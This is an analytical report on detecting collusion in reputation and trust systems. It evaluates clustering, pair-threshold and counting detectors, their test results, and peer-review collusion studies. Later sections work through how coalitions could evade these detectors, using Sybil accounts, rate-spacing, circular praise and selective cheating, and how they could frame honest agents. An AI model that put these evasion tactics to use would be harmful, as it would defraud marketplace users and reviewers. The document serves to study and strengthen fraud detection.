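The δ of 0.11 in the later paper equals 0.88/n, which is nearly twice as high relative to the average. Cotronei and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the network administrator rather than deriving it from a formula, and they acknowledge that it is arbitrary.

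A fixed δ also becomes more lenient as the method removes agents. In the example, 0.11 is 88% of the average reputation in the first round, 66% in the second and 44% in the third. Tying δ to the number of remaining agents, n, would prevent this, but the right multiple of 1/n would still be hard to find. By the same arithmetic, the example would need a δ between about 0.66/n and 0.73/n, so 0.46/n would still fail.

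The number of clusters, k, matters just as much. If we set k to 3 in the example, which is one too few, spectral clustering merges the colluding pair {5, 6} with the honest pair {7, 8}. Their joint average is 0.091, so the method flags and removes all four. The other colluders, agents 3 and 4, then have an average reputation of 0.183 among the four remaining agents, and the method misses them.

Cotronei and colleagues suggest two ways to choose k. The first is the eigengap heuristic, which sorts the eigenvalues of the Laplacian and looks for a k where the first k are very small and the next is much larger. In the example, the eigenvalues are roughly 0, 0.43, 0.50, 0.82 and then 1.35 or more. The largest gap comes after the fourth, which correctly suggests four clusters, but the gap after the first is nearly as large. Cotronei and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristic works well for distinct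 clusters but fails when they overlap.

The paper's second suggestion, based on experiments, is to set k to about log(n) for large networks. With 10,000 agents, the natural logarithm is about 9, so the average cluster has more than 1,000 members. A coalition of ten is unlikely to form its own cluster. The method would flag the coalition only if it fell in a large cluster with a low overall reputation, and would then flag everyone else in that cluster too.

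Cotronei and colleagues say in their conclusion that they currently choose k by trying different values and keeping the one with the best results. This is possible in a simulation, where the researchers know who is colluding, but an operator doesn't know that and so can't tell which value works best. The 2023 and 2024 papers both list the choice of δ and k as unsolved problems, and the 2024 paper also leaves the sensitivity of the results to k for future study.

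### Comparing a cluster with random groups

Kerr and Cohen (2012), in *Detecting and Identifying Coalitions*, tested an algorithm for detecting several groups of colluders on simulated markets with up to four coalitions. Cotronei and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no algorithm besides their own that specifically deals with several groups.

One method starts from how much each agent benefits or harms every other agent. In a market, this is the sum of one agent's positive and negative reviews of another, weighted by the value of each sale. Members of a coalition favour the same agents, so they should have similar lists of whom they benefit and harm. The method uses k-means to group agents with similar lists.

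It then calculates how much the members of each cluster benefit one another on average. A cluster of m agents has m(m − 1) such relationships, counting each direction separately. The method draws many random groups of m agents from the whole community and does the same calculation for each. If the cluster's average is so high that it would rarely arise by chance, the method labels every member as part of a coalition.

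This does not need δ, although the operator still has to choose the number of clusters and decide how rare is rare enough. The method can also return no coalitions. But it cannot separate collusion from honest cooperation, and Kerr and Cohen say they are looking for coalitions "malicious or otherwise". If we treat trust as benefit in the eight-agent example, agents 1 and 2 give each other 0.9, the same as in the two coalitions, compared with an average of 0.46 across the whole community.

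Clustering can also be used only as a preliminary step, to reduce the work for another detector. Wu and Konstantinidis describe a method by Shen and colleagues that uses k-means this way.

### Looking for agents who agree about others

Niknafs and colleagues define similarity differently. Their colluder similarity measure asks whether two agents rate the same third parties in the same way. Suppose agents v and w have both received services from c other agents. For each of these agents x, let p_vx be v's positive ratings of x minus its negative ones, divided by the number of transactions between them. The similarity of v and w is then

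1 − √(sum over x of (p_vx − p_wx)² / c)

This equals 1 if they agree completely. If they share three suppliers, agree about two and hold opposite opinions of the third, it falls to 1 − √(4/3), or about −0.15. The idea is that colluders praise the same friends and criticise the same outsiders.

Honest agents who judge accurately also agree with each other, so the method first narrows the suspects by how often they rate. Each agent has a "trust manager", another member of the network that keeps track of its ratings. If one agent praises another more often than a threshold allows, the trust manager reports both to a central component. In the paper's simulations, the threshold is the average interaction frequency plus 0.3.

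The central component then goes through the suspects:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of suspects and start with the most similar pair.
2. Add every other suspect whose similarity to both members of the pair is above a second threshold.
3. Remove an agent from the group if another member has given it more than a set number of negative ratings.
4. Move on to the next most similar pair, and return a list of all agents that remain in any group.

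The list doesn't show which agents colluded with each other, but it is enough for an operator who only wants to ignore the colluders' ratings. With n suspects in a community of m agents, the number of steps grows as n²m + n⁴. For 100 suspects among 10,000 agents, both terms are 100 million. With 1,000 suspects, the second term rises to a trillion, so the method is practical only if the first filter leaves few suspects.

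As printed, the pseudocode cannot detect a coalition of two, because step 2 adds only third parties to a group and never the pair itself. This doesn't affect trios, since each member is the third party for the other two. But an isolated pair has no third party, so neither member is added. The gap is serious because Li and colleagues found mostly pairs on Amazon and Overstock. It is easily fixed by also adding both members of the pair.

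### Updating clusters as the network changes

All of these methods take a snapshot of the ratings. Ramamoorthy, Vaidyanathan and Sundaram (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Clustering in Dynamic Networks with Distributed Online Life-Long Learning*, try to keep the clusters up to date while agents join, leave and change their behaviour. Each agent maintains its own trust values and its own division of the network into clusters, and repeatedly goes through five steps:

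1. **Reset.** Move every trust value part of the way back to a baseline, so that old information fades.
2. **Communication.** Exchange trust values and clusters with neighbouring agents.
3. **Trust fusion.** Mix the agent's own trust in each other agent with a weighted average of its neighbours' trust in that agent.
4. **Learning.** Adjust the trust values to recent interactions and update the clusters.
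5. **Consensus.** Combine the agents' separate clusters into one division of the network, with less weight on older data.

The experiments use a decay factor of 0.5, so the reset moves each trust value halfway to the baseline. If the baseline is 1, the value at which all agents start, a trust value that has fallen to 0.2 rises to 0.6. The reset helps a reformed agent recover, but it also restores some of the trust a colluder has lost. In the consensus step, the same factor halves the weight of data with each unit of time.

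The consensus step in Ramamoorthy and colleagues' method takes a weighted average of the agents' clusterings, but they don't explain how to match the clusters before averaging. Matching is necessary because cluster numbers are arbitrary, so one agent's cluster 1 may be another's cluster 2. They also don't give a rule like δ for deciding which of the final clusters are colluding. Their main test doesn't settle this either, since it measures how well the clusters match the topics of scientific papers in a citation network.

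## How accurate are these detectors, and what were they tested on?

To measure precision and recall, researchers need to know which agents colluded. This is rarely known for real communities, so most tests use simulations, where researchers choose the colluders and generate ratings to match. Niknafs and colleagues used simulated communities, as did Kerr and Cohen. The three-threshold rule and the clustering method were also tested on simulated communities.

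Marcianò and colleagues first tested the clustering method on 500 simulated users. They deliberately blurred the line between the two sides. Some colluders received fairly high trust from outsiders, and some honest users received low trust from most of the community. The results were:

| Users who collude | "Identified malicious agents" | "False positive rate" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 28% |
| 15% | 72% | 28% |
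| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 86% | 14% |

The two result columns add up to 100% in every row, which is odd because the share of colluders a method finds and the share of honest users it wrongly flags are measured on different people. If we take the labels literally, the method in the first row found 36 of the 50 colluders and wrongly flagged 126 of the 450 honest users. Its precision would then be low, since only 22% of the users it flagged would be colluders.

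More likely, both columns describe the flagged users, of whom 72% were colluding and 28% were honest. The first column would then be precision, and the table doesn't give recall, so the method may have found nearly every colluder or only a few. The second column could also count the colluders the method missed, in which case we learn nothing about honest users.

### The pair rule against the clustering method

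The later paper by Cotronei and colleagues compares the clustering method with the pair rule in communities of up to 10,000 agents. Marcianò (2024), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a doctoral thesis, prints precision and recall for what appear to be the same simulations. There are 50 combinations of community size and share of colluders, including these:

| Agents | Colluding | Pair rule: precision | Pair rule: recall | Clustering: precision | Clustering: recall |
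|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 15% | 0.32 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 25% | 0.46 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.15 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 0.35 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.77 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The pair rule finds every colluder but also flags many honest agents. In communities of 100 to 500 agents, 15% of them colluding, both texts report its precision as 0.27 to 0.55, although the table in the thesis shows 0.26 to 0.44. The clustering method's precision in the same communities is between 0.94 and 1.

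Clustering makes far fewer false accusations than the pair rule, as Cotronei and colleagues conclude, but their recall figures contradict their claim that it finds colluders just as effectively. With 10,000 agents and 20% colluding, clustering misses about 1,260 of the 2,000 colluders. The pair rule finds all 2,000 but wrongly flags about 670 honest agents. The F-score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.86 for the pair rule here and 0.53 for clustering.

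Two choices in the test also favour clustering. The researchers picked the number of clusters that gave the best results, which an operator couldn't do. They also used the version of the pair rule that tests every agent. The stricter version, which tests only agents with a partner, would make fewer false accusations.

Clustering is also slower. Cotronei and colleagues report that it took about 1,700 seconds, compared with just over 100 for the pair rule. They say the computing time grows with the cube of the number of agents. If the 1,700 seconds was for 10,000 agents, 100,000 agents would take nearly three weeks on the same computer.

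### An error "a thousand times lower"

In their 2024 paper on improving EigenTrust, Cotronei and colleagues report an error about a thousand times lower than EigenTrust's. This error measures how much each correction distorts the reputations of honest agents after the detector has flagged the suspects. They say they are not trying to improve the detection itself, so the figure does not show how well the method detects colluders.

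To calculate the error, they delete all flagged agents from the trust matrix and solve the reputation equation for the rest. They treat the result as the ideal and compare it with the reputations from the two corrections (EigenTrust with pre-trust, and the edited matrix). The error is the size of the difference divided by the size of the ideal.

With 1,000 agents and 10% colluding, the error is 0.015 for EigenTrust and 0.000013 for the edited matrix, so EigenTrust's error is about 1,150 times as large. The ratio is about 110 with 100 agents and 35,000 with 25,000.

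Both corrections start from the same flags, and "honest" here means unflagged. If the detector wrongly flags 50 agents, they drop out of the comparison, and if it misses 50 colluders, they count as honest, so the error can be tiny even when the flags are wrong. The choice of ideal also lowers the edited matrix's error, because removing nearly all of the flagged agents' influence is almost the same as deleting them.

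### Eight colluders among 200 agents

Li and colleagues tested their counting method on a simulated file-sharing network of 200 agents, eight of which colluded in pairs. Honest agents shared a bad file 20% of the time, while colluders shared one 40% or 80% of the time, depending on the experiment.

EigenTrust alone worked when 80% of the colluders' files were bad, but when only 40% were bad, the colluders got higher reputations than the pre-trusted agents, whose files were always good. Adding the counting method identified all eight colluders and set their reputations to zero.

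However, these colluders were easy to find. In each round of the simulation, an honest agent requests at most one file and so gives at most one rating, while each colluder rates its partner ten times. A program that counted ratings without checking whether they were positive could have separated the two groups perfectly.

If 60% of a colluder's files are good, about 60% of its ratings from outsiders are positive, so the detector can catch it only if T_b is above 60%. Li and colleagues report a far lower value for Amazon, 1.63%, though that figure is doubtful.

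### Tests on real ratings

Li and colleagues can't confirm that their suspects on Amazon and Overstock colluded, so they can't measure precision or recall on this real data. They identified suspects by the same frequent, uniform praise that their detector flags, so the detector would flag the same raters whether or not they colluded.

The Maze study by Lian and colleagues detected several types of collusion among the network's users. Studies like this help show what suspicious behaviour looks like, but measuring a detector's accuracy requires a separate way to find out who colluded.

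Allahbakhsh, Ignjatovic and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems*, used human judgement for this. They started with more than 7 million Amazon ratings of over 500,000 products. Since reviewers rate products and not each other, there is no mutual trust to measure. Their method instead looks for groups of reviewers who all rated the same three or more products. It gives each group a score from 0 to 1, the average of four indicators:

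- how similar the members' ratings are
- how close together in time they posted them
- how much of the rating comes from members who rated the same product repeatedly
- what share of the members often disagree with the majority

They then picked 20 of these groups at random and asked experts to check them by hand, using the ratings, written reviews and other information on Amazon's site. The experts judged seven groups to be collusive and 13 to be honest. With a threshold of 0.4, the method flagged seven groups, five of which the experts had also judged collusive, so its precision and recall were both 71%.

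This is better evidence than a simulation, but the sample is very small. Finding five out of seven gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 29% to 96%. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.4 because it worked best on these 20 groups, so the result would probably be worse on new ones. The recall ignores any coalition that the initial search missed. The experts' judgments were also opinions, based mostly on the same ratings and reviews that colluders can fake.

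### Colluders made to fit the detector

The main weakness of the simulations is that they define collusion as high mutual trust and low outside trust, then test for it using the same pattern. If researchers create colluders who fit that pattern, the detector should find them.

The pair rule's recall is 1 in all 50 combinations, which suggests that the simulated colluders always followed the pattern. It's hard to be sure, because Cotronei and colleagues report the size of each community and the share of colluders, but not how they generated the trust values or how many coalitions there were.

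In the 2023 test, with 500 users and blurred categories, the clustering method's precision was between 0.72 and 0.86, on the most likely reading of the table. In the later test with 500 agents, it was between 0.98 and 1. The difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the colluders the researchers invent, though the threshold δ may also have changed between the tests.

Simulated communities may also have far denser trust data than real ones. In the printed examples, nearly every agent has an opinion of every other agent. Overstock had roughly 100,000 users and 450,000 transactions. Even if both sides had rated every transaction and no two users had traded twice, the ratings would fill only 0.009% of the trust matrix. Cotronei and colleagues expect their method to do worse in sparse networks and say it still needs testing on real data.

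### What happens when collusion is rare

Precision depends on how common collusion is, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector finds 95% of colluders and wrongly flags 2% of honest agents. In a community of 10,000, this gives:

| Agents who collude | Colluders flagged | Honest agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,375 | 150 | 94% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
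| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |

The detector works equally well in every row. But when 1% of agents collude, there are 99 honest agents for every colluder, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false flags than true ones. To reach 90% precision in that row, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 940 honest agents.

With 500 agents, the pair rule's precision rises from 0.11 to 0.46 as the share of colluders grows from 5% to 25%, mostly because there are more colluders to find. Its recall is always 1, so we can calculate from the precision that it flags between 34% and 44% of honest agents at every share of colluders. Cotronei and colleagues instead take the rise in precision as a sign that the rule works well when there are many colluders.

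The smallest colluding share tested was 5%, but the same calculation can be used to estimate precision at lower shares. With 10,000 agents and 5% colluding, the clustering method flags about 0.65% of honest agents and the pair rule flags about 30%. If these rates stayed the same with 1% colluding and both methods found every colluder, precision would be about 61% for the clustering method and 3% for the pair rule.

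Nobody knows how common collusion is in real communities, but the Amazon data suggest that it is more common among sellers than buyers. The 18 suspicious sellers were 19% of those that Li and colleagues examined. Since a typical buyer dealt with the same seller only once a year, the ratings must come from at least about 20,000 buyers, and the 139 suspicious raters were less than 1% of these. A method that performs well on sellers could therefore be wrong about most of the buyers it flags.

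### Honest agents who look like colluders

A wrongly flagged agent can lose its entire reputation or its place in the community, and some honest agents run a much higher risk than others.

The pair rule can flag newcomers even if every customer so far was satisfied, because few agents have had a chance to trust them. The counting method of Li and colleagues ignores newcomers until they have built up ratings and a reputation. Allahbakhsh and colleagues removed everyone who had reviewed fewer than ten products, so we can't tell from their test how newcomers would fare.

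Cotronei and colleagues attribute most of the pair rule's false positives to honest agents that get little trust because they perform poorly. Clustering sometimes flags these agents too. Since reputations always add up to 1, some agents have to be below average even if everyone is competent.

People with the same tastes can also look like a coalition. Suppose five fans of a band give its last three albums five stars, and all of them review the newest one on the day it comes out. The method of Allahbakhsh and colleagues gives them the maximum score of 1 for similar ratings. They also get 1 for timing, because that indicator uses only the product whose ratings are closest together in time. Even with 0 on the other two indicators, their average is 0.5, above the threshold of 0.4.

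Another problem with the similarity indicator is that it compares the proportions between a reviewer's ratings and ignores how high they are. A fan who gives three albums five stars each and a critic who gives them one star each therefore count as agreeing perfectly.

Specialists who mostly work with each other are the hardest case. For example, a community of 1,000 agents might include ten translators of rare languages. Each translator gives 90% of its trust to the other nine, and each outsider gives the group 0.1% of its trust because outsiders rarely need a translator. Each translator then receives about 0.1 units of trust from outside. The pair rule flags all ten if γ is slightly above that amount and α is low enough to count them as partners.

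The clustering method would leave the translators alone if it put them in their own cluster, because the formula R = x/(x + 1 − y) gives them about 1% of all reputation, almost exactly their share of the population. Ten colluders with the same trust values would also hold 1%, so the method would leave them alone too. Any rule that uses only the trust matrix has to treat the two groups alike. The counting method uses the share of positive ratings from outsiders, so it could tell the groups apart if the translators' few outside customers were satisfied and the colluders' were not.

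## Which signals can a coalition change to avoid the flag?

The ten translators and the ten colluders with identical trust values are one case of a general argument:

1. Some detectors base their verdict on ratings and nothing else.
2. A coalition chooses the ratings that its members give, and it can earn good ratings from outsiders by serving them well.
3. Some honest groups produce the same ratings as a coalition that does both.

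These detectors therefore can't separate such coalitions from the honest groups they imitate. Neither a better algorithm nor added randomness would help, because the two inputs are identical. A detector that flags the honest groups 2% of the time also flags their imitators 2% of the time. Precision then depends only on how many groups of each kind exist. If there are nine honest groups for every coalition with the same ratings, nine out of ten flags on these groups will be wrong.

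The three-threshold rule and the clustering method fit the first premise because they use only the trust matrix. SocialTrust doesn't quite fit it because it also uses friendships and shared interests. A coalition might fake those too, but it would have to do more than change its ratings.

A coalition that changes its ratings to avoid the flag may lose reputation, depending on which ratings it changes. Its share of reputation is R = x/(x + 1 − y), where x is the share of outsiders' trust that it receives and y is the share of its own trust that it keeps. Members can rearrange praise among themselves without lowering R, because y stays the same. Giving more trust to outsiders lowers y, and therefore R. If x is 1%, cutting y from 90% to 50% reduces the coalition's share of reputation from 9.1% to 2.0%. To get back to 9.1%, it would need five times as much trust from outsiders.

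The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody knows how common these honest groups are. The simulations described so far don't measure this, and 20 hand-checked groups of Amazon reviewers are too few to give a rate. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* claims to protect innocent collaborators by limiting false flags to 1%, but it calculates this limit by comparing a suspected group with random groups of the same size, and honest reviewers who prefer the same kind of paper aren't a random group. Its main dataset also couldn't reveal this problem, because the researchers assigned reviewers to papers at random.

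The argument shows that a perfect disguise is possible, but not how often coalitions achieve one. Most coalitions will only be able to change the particular signals that a detector measures.

### Size and symmetry of mutual trust

A coalition can deliberately fail the pair rule's test for size (α) or its test for symmetry (β). Suppose its members give all their trust to each other and outsiders give them none:

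| Coalition | Trust between two members | Counted as mutual trust? | Remaining sum per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who praise each other | 1 and 1 | yes | 0 |
| Four who split their trust evenly | 0.33 and 0.33 | no, if α is above 0.33 | 1 |
| Three who praise each other in a circle | 1 and 0 | no, if β is below 1 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the rule subtracts nothing, so it counts praise from inside the coalition as outside trust. The members have a remaining sum of 1, while the five poorly rated honest agents in Marcianò's 12-agent example have between 0.2 and 0.29. A γ that flags these colluders would also flag those honest agents.

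The printed tables in that example allow an α of up to 0.382, so the four would escape with α at 0.35 but not at 0.3. Lowering α only raises the number of members a coalition needs to escape. With α at 0.04, about the lowest the example allows, a coalition of 27 could escape by splitting its trust evenly.

The later version of the rule, which computes α from the matrix, is harder to avoid this way. It sets α so low that every agent's favourite counts as highly trusted, so the four members' trust in each other counts too. But it still misses the circle, where no trust is returned. A single agent can also change α for everyone. In the 14-agent example, α is 0.21, and one agent that spread its trust evenly over the other 13 would lower it to 0.077. Honest agents with modest trust in each other could then become suspects.

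A circle may also escape the clustering method. Two neighbours in the circle have trust values of 1 and 0, which gives them a similarity score of 0.45. In the eight-agent example of Cotronei and colleagues, two agents who distrust each other equally score 1. Spectral clustering is therefore unlikely to group the members of a circle together. The circle can still collect considerable reputation, as Kamvar and colleagues showed by simulating a closed chain.

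### Outside trust

A coalition can easily get outside trust by creating Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party controls in the same community. If an extra account gives half its trust to each of two colluders, both of their remaining sums rise by 0.5, which is more than twice any γ that works in the 12-agent example. The colluders give nothing back, so the rule doesn't count the link as mutual unless β is at least 0.5. The extra account needs no reputation, because the pair rule adds up trust without weighting it by who gives it. The rule may flag the extra account, but losing it would do the coalition little harm.

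Good service is slower but earns trust from honest agents, and a seller can then cheat selectively. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested this on five reputation systems in a simulated market with 100 buyers. There were 250 honest sellers, 250 who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who followed a cheating strategy. The table shows the average cheater's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the last 500 of 1,000 days:

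| System | Cheats at random | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Honest for 45 days, then cheats for 15 | Several strategies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 6,765% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 578% |

Sellers who were honest about cheap goods and cheated on expensive ones earned more than honest sellers in four of the five systems. The exception was Basic Trunits, where a seller must stake an amount of trust that depends on the price. The last column shows sellers who combined strategies by running each from a separate account. These cheaters didn't know which system they faced, and Kerr and Cohen chose the settings, such as the 45 days, without trying to optimise them.

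The experiment did not include collusion, and buyers always reported honestly. It therefore shows that a seller can earn enough trust from honest buyers to profit by cheating them, but not that a coalition would do equally well. Cheaters also made up two thirds of the sellers, an unusually high share.

### How mutual praise can beat the cluster threshold

The clustering method flags clusters based on their average reputation, so colluders who give each other higher trust scores need less trust from outsiders to avoid the flag.

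The following figures are this report's own arithmetic. Take a community of 100 agents with a coalition of ten that forms its own cluster, and set δ to 0.46/n, or 0.0046. The method flags the coalition if its average reputation, R/10, is at most 0.0046, which means that R is at most 4.6%. Putting this into the formula for R gives

x ≤ 0.046(1 − y)/(1 − 0.046) ≈ 0.048(1 − y)

If all 100 agents spread their trust evenly, the ten members would keep 9% of theirs and receive about 10% of everyone else's. The table compares the outside trust they need with that 10%:

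| Trust kept inside the coalition (y) | Flagged if outsiders give it at most (x) | Compared with an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4.4% | 43% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.48% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.048% | 0.5% |

At y = 90%, the coalition needs about 0.5% of outsiders' trust to avoid the flag, which a single honest customer could supply. If the 90 outsiders have equal reputations and one of them gives half its trust to the coalition, then x, the coalition's share of outsiders' trust, is 0.5/90, or 0.56%. The coalition then avoids the flag even if the other 89 give it no trust.

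Under a stricter threshold, honest agents would still need more trust from outsiders than colluders would. At 0.88/n, the level that Cotronei and colleagues used in their eight-agent example, the coalition would need 4.8% of outsiders' trust to avoid the flag at y = 50% and just under 1% at y = 90%. Ten honest agents who keep only 9% of their trust among themselves would need 8.8%.

### Frequency

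The simplest way to avoid being flagged by Li and colleagues' counting method is for each member to rate any other at most 19 times a year, one below the threshold. The busiest suspected pair on Amazon had 55 ratings, which a coalition could keep under the threshold by spreading them over three partner accounts. If ten members each rated the other nine 19 times, each would receive 171 false ratings without any pair reaching the threshold.

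The coalition loses nothing this way if members are easy to find. Two colluders without helpers could instead keep rating each other frequently and add some negative ratings. If the method requires 90% of a partner's ratings to be positive, an agent with 55 ratings from its partner can escape the flag if six of them are negative. Its net gain falls from 55 to 43. Only one of the two has to take this loss, because the method flags a pair only if the ratings in both directions are suspicious.

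### Timing

Timing makes up a quarter of the collusion score that Allahbakhsh and colleagues use. Colluders who rate like the five fans of a band would score 0.5, above the threshold of 0.4. If they space out their reviews enough to halve the timing indicator, the score drops to 0.375 and they avoid the flag. However, they must do this for every product they promote, which slows them down.

Colluders can also alternate between honest and dishonest periods. In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, buyers learned only after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, so a seller could behave well for 45 days, cheat for 15 and open a new account before its reputation reflected the cheating. This was more profitable than honesty in three of the five systems, although the advantage in Basic Trunits was only 1%. Beta and TRAVOS did better than Kerr and Cohen expected, apparently because buyers had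 already found honest sellers and preferred them to newcomers.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that agents who alternate in this way can exploit four types of trust model indefinitely if they choose the right cycle length. In a fifth model, AER, no single cycle length works forever, because a cheater needs more good deeds with each cycle to regain the same level of trust. The resets in the method of Ramamoorthy and colleagues make trust easier to regain. With the same settings as in the earlier example, three resets would lift a cheater's trust value from 0.2 to 0.9 with no new interactions.

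### Making honest agents look guilty

A coalition can also use the detector against others. In the 12-agent example, agents 1 to 3 trust each other highly and avoid the flag only because agents 8 to 12 trust them too. Suppose those five agents take that trust away and share it out evenly among themselves:

| Agents | Remaining sum before | Remaining sum after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, honest and highly regarded | 1.49–1.51 | 0.005–0.007 |
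| 4–7, colluding | 0.022–0.025 | 0.022–0.025 |
| 8–12, now making the accusation | 0.20–0.29 | 1.1–1.2 |

The three best agents in the community now appear more collusive than the original colluders. With an α of 0.35, any γ that previously flagged agents 4 to 7 will now flag agents 1 to 7. It won't flag any of the five accusers, because none of them gives another more than 0.27 of its trust.

These five make up a large part of a small community. In a larger community, a coalition could withdraw only its own members' trust, because normalisation turns negative totals into zeros. The attack is therefore most dangerous to newcomers and specialists, who may depend on only a few customers.

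The counting method lacks this protection because it counts negative ratings in full. Suppose two honest agents often do business together and rate each other well, and each has 100 ratings from others, 95 of them positive. If the method flags partners when fewer than 60% of their other ratings are positive, 59 false negative ratings for each agent are enough to trigger the flag. Three accounts could supply these by rating each agent 20 times. Too many false ratings would prevent the flag, because the method ignores agents whose reputation is too low, but they would still ruin the pair's reputation.

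Under the clustering method, a coalition can get honest agents flagged just by having its members trust one another heavily. Suppose the ten colluders from the δ example give 99% of their trust to one another and receive 1.5% of outsiders' trust. They then hold 60% of all reputation, and the 90 honest agents share the other 40%, an average of 0.0044 each. This is below the δ of 0.0046, so the method would flag a cluster of honest agents with that average reputation and clear the coalition.

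### Tests of disguised colluders in peer review

Two studies from 2026 simulate reviewers at scientific conferences who collude and try to avoid detection. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) studies bidding, where reviewers state which papers they would like to review. Colluders bid on each other's papers and then give them high scores. The simulated conference has 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom collude.

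Xing and Brian tested four types of detector. They looked for unusual bidding, for dense groups of reviewers and papers, for short cycles of reviewers linked to each other's papers, and for reviewers whose expertise doesn't match the paper. Each detector was allowed to flag 5% of honest reviewers. The table gives the F-scores and the share of collusive bids that got the reviewer assigned to the intended paper:

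| Colluders' strategy | Unusual bids | Dense groups | Short cycles | Poor match | Successful bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, no disguise | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.047 | 31.2% |
| Pairs who also bid on similar papers | 0.000 | 0.164 | 0.322 | 0.030 | 27.1% |
| Circles of three or more | 0.079 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.049 | 25.5% |
| Pairs who fake a match in expertise | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.085 | 85.9% |
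| All disguises combined | 0.127 | 0.216 | 0.115 | 0.063 | 67.3% |

With 5% of reviewers colluding and 5% of honest reviewers flagged, even a detector that found every colluder would have an F-score of only 0.68. The best result, 0.322, corresponds to finding about 37% of the colluders with about 28% precision.

In Xing and Brian's results, only the circle clearly worked as a disguise, cutting the cycle detector's score from 0.156 to 0.032. Their table doesn't support their broader conclusion that easy disguises defeat each type of detector. The detectors did badly even when colluders used no disguise, because the simulation paired reviewers who worked on similar topics and so had an innocent reason to bid on each other's papers. Bidding on extra papers made colluders easier to catch, which Xing and Brian explain by noting that a reviewer who bids more widely is more likely to form a short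 cycle with an honest author by chance.

Circles pushed only 13 honest papers out of the conference, compared with 51 for pairs who disguised their bids, because each member of a circle receives only one inflated review. A circle has no such disadvantage in a normalised trust matrix, because one partner can pass on a member's entire trust.

The other study, *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, tests milder collusion. It simulates coalitions by changing some of the real scores from a large conference and a small review experiment. In the most obvious version, members give each other's papers top scores and mark down everyone else's. In the subtler versions, they shift scores by only 10% or 20% of the scale, collude half the time at random, or interfere only with papers near the acceptance cut-off.

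Three tests remove a suspected group's reviews, or examine them, to find out:

- how many of the group's own papers were accepted because of its reviews
- how far its reviews lowered the scores of other papers
- how much reviewers disagreed about the group's papers

The disagreement test was designed to catch the subtle strategies, but at the large conference it missed them even in groups of 150, the largest size tested. There it detected only obvious collusion and pure self-promotion, and only in groups of at least 80. In the small experiment it detected nothing, partly because large coalitions wrote so many of the reviews of their own papers that few honest reviewers were left to disagree with them.

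The other tests did better. Together, the three reliably detected most strategies once the group had about 20 members at the large conference or about 25 in the small experiment. Mild bias and occasional collusion were among the hardest to detect. But these tests started with a known suspect group, and they were reliable only for groups much larger than a pair or trio.

### What does a disguise cost the coalition?

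A common reply is that a coalition has to behave so well to avoid detection that it gains little and does little harm. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, support part of this. They study raters who tell the truth to gain trust and then start lying, and they measure harm by how little a user can learn from the ratings about the raters' real experiences.

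Suppose half of all raters are honest and the user finds out after each rating whether it was true. Ten yes-or-no ratings from an honest rater carry ten bits of information. If dishonest raters tell the truth at first and then always lie, the user still gets nine bits on average, because someone who reliably lies is as informative as someone who reliably tells the truth. Wang and colleagues found that the most harmful attackers lie unpredictably and, from the start, lie more often than they tell the truth.

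However, this measures users' losses and leaves out the reputation and sales a coalition wants. Users who can't check old ratings also won't know when to reverse a liar's advice.

Disguise can also make it harder for a coalition to hold together. Xing and Brian point out that a reviewer already assigned a partner's paper gains nothing by inflating its score, because the reviewer's own paper depends on what the partner does. Inflating the score also takes effort and risks punishment, so strangers who meet only once have no reason to keep their promises. The agreement can last if they expect to meet again and can tell who cheated. Identifying cheaters is harder in a circle, because each member sees only whether they received the good review they were owed. This is less of a problem on sites where everyone can see who rated whom.

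Xing and Brian list FRAUDAR, a detector by Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), among the methods designed to resist camouflage. It looks for an unusually dense set of raters and products, where density is the sum of the weights of the ratings in the set divided by the number of raters and products in it. Each rating has a weight of 1/log(d + c), where d is the number of ratings the product has and c is a small constant, so ratings of popular products count for less.

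FRAUDAR starts with all raters and products and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least to the density. It returns the densest set it finds along the way. This set is at least half as dense as the densest one that exists, so if its density is g, no coalition can have a density above 2g.

Suppose m colluders promote q products, and at least a share λ of each product's ratings come from the colluders. If each colluder rates a product at most once, no product has more than m/λ ratings, so every false rating has a weight of at least 1/log(m/λ + c). The number of false ratings, E, is therefore limited to

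E ≤ 2g(m + q) log(m/λ + c)

For example, with 100 colluders, ten products, a density of 0.5, c = 5 and natural logarithms, the coalition can have at most 585 of the 1,000 possible false ratings if half of each product's ratings are false. The limit rises to 760 if only a tenth are false, so attracting many honest customers doesn't help much. Rating other, honest products doesn't help, because it leaves the weights of the false ratings unchanged.

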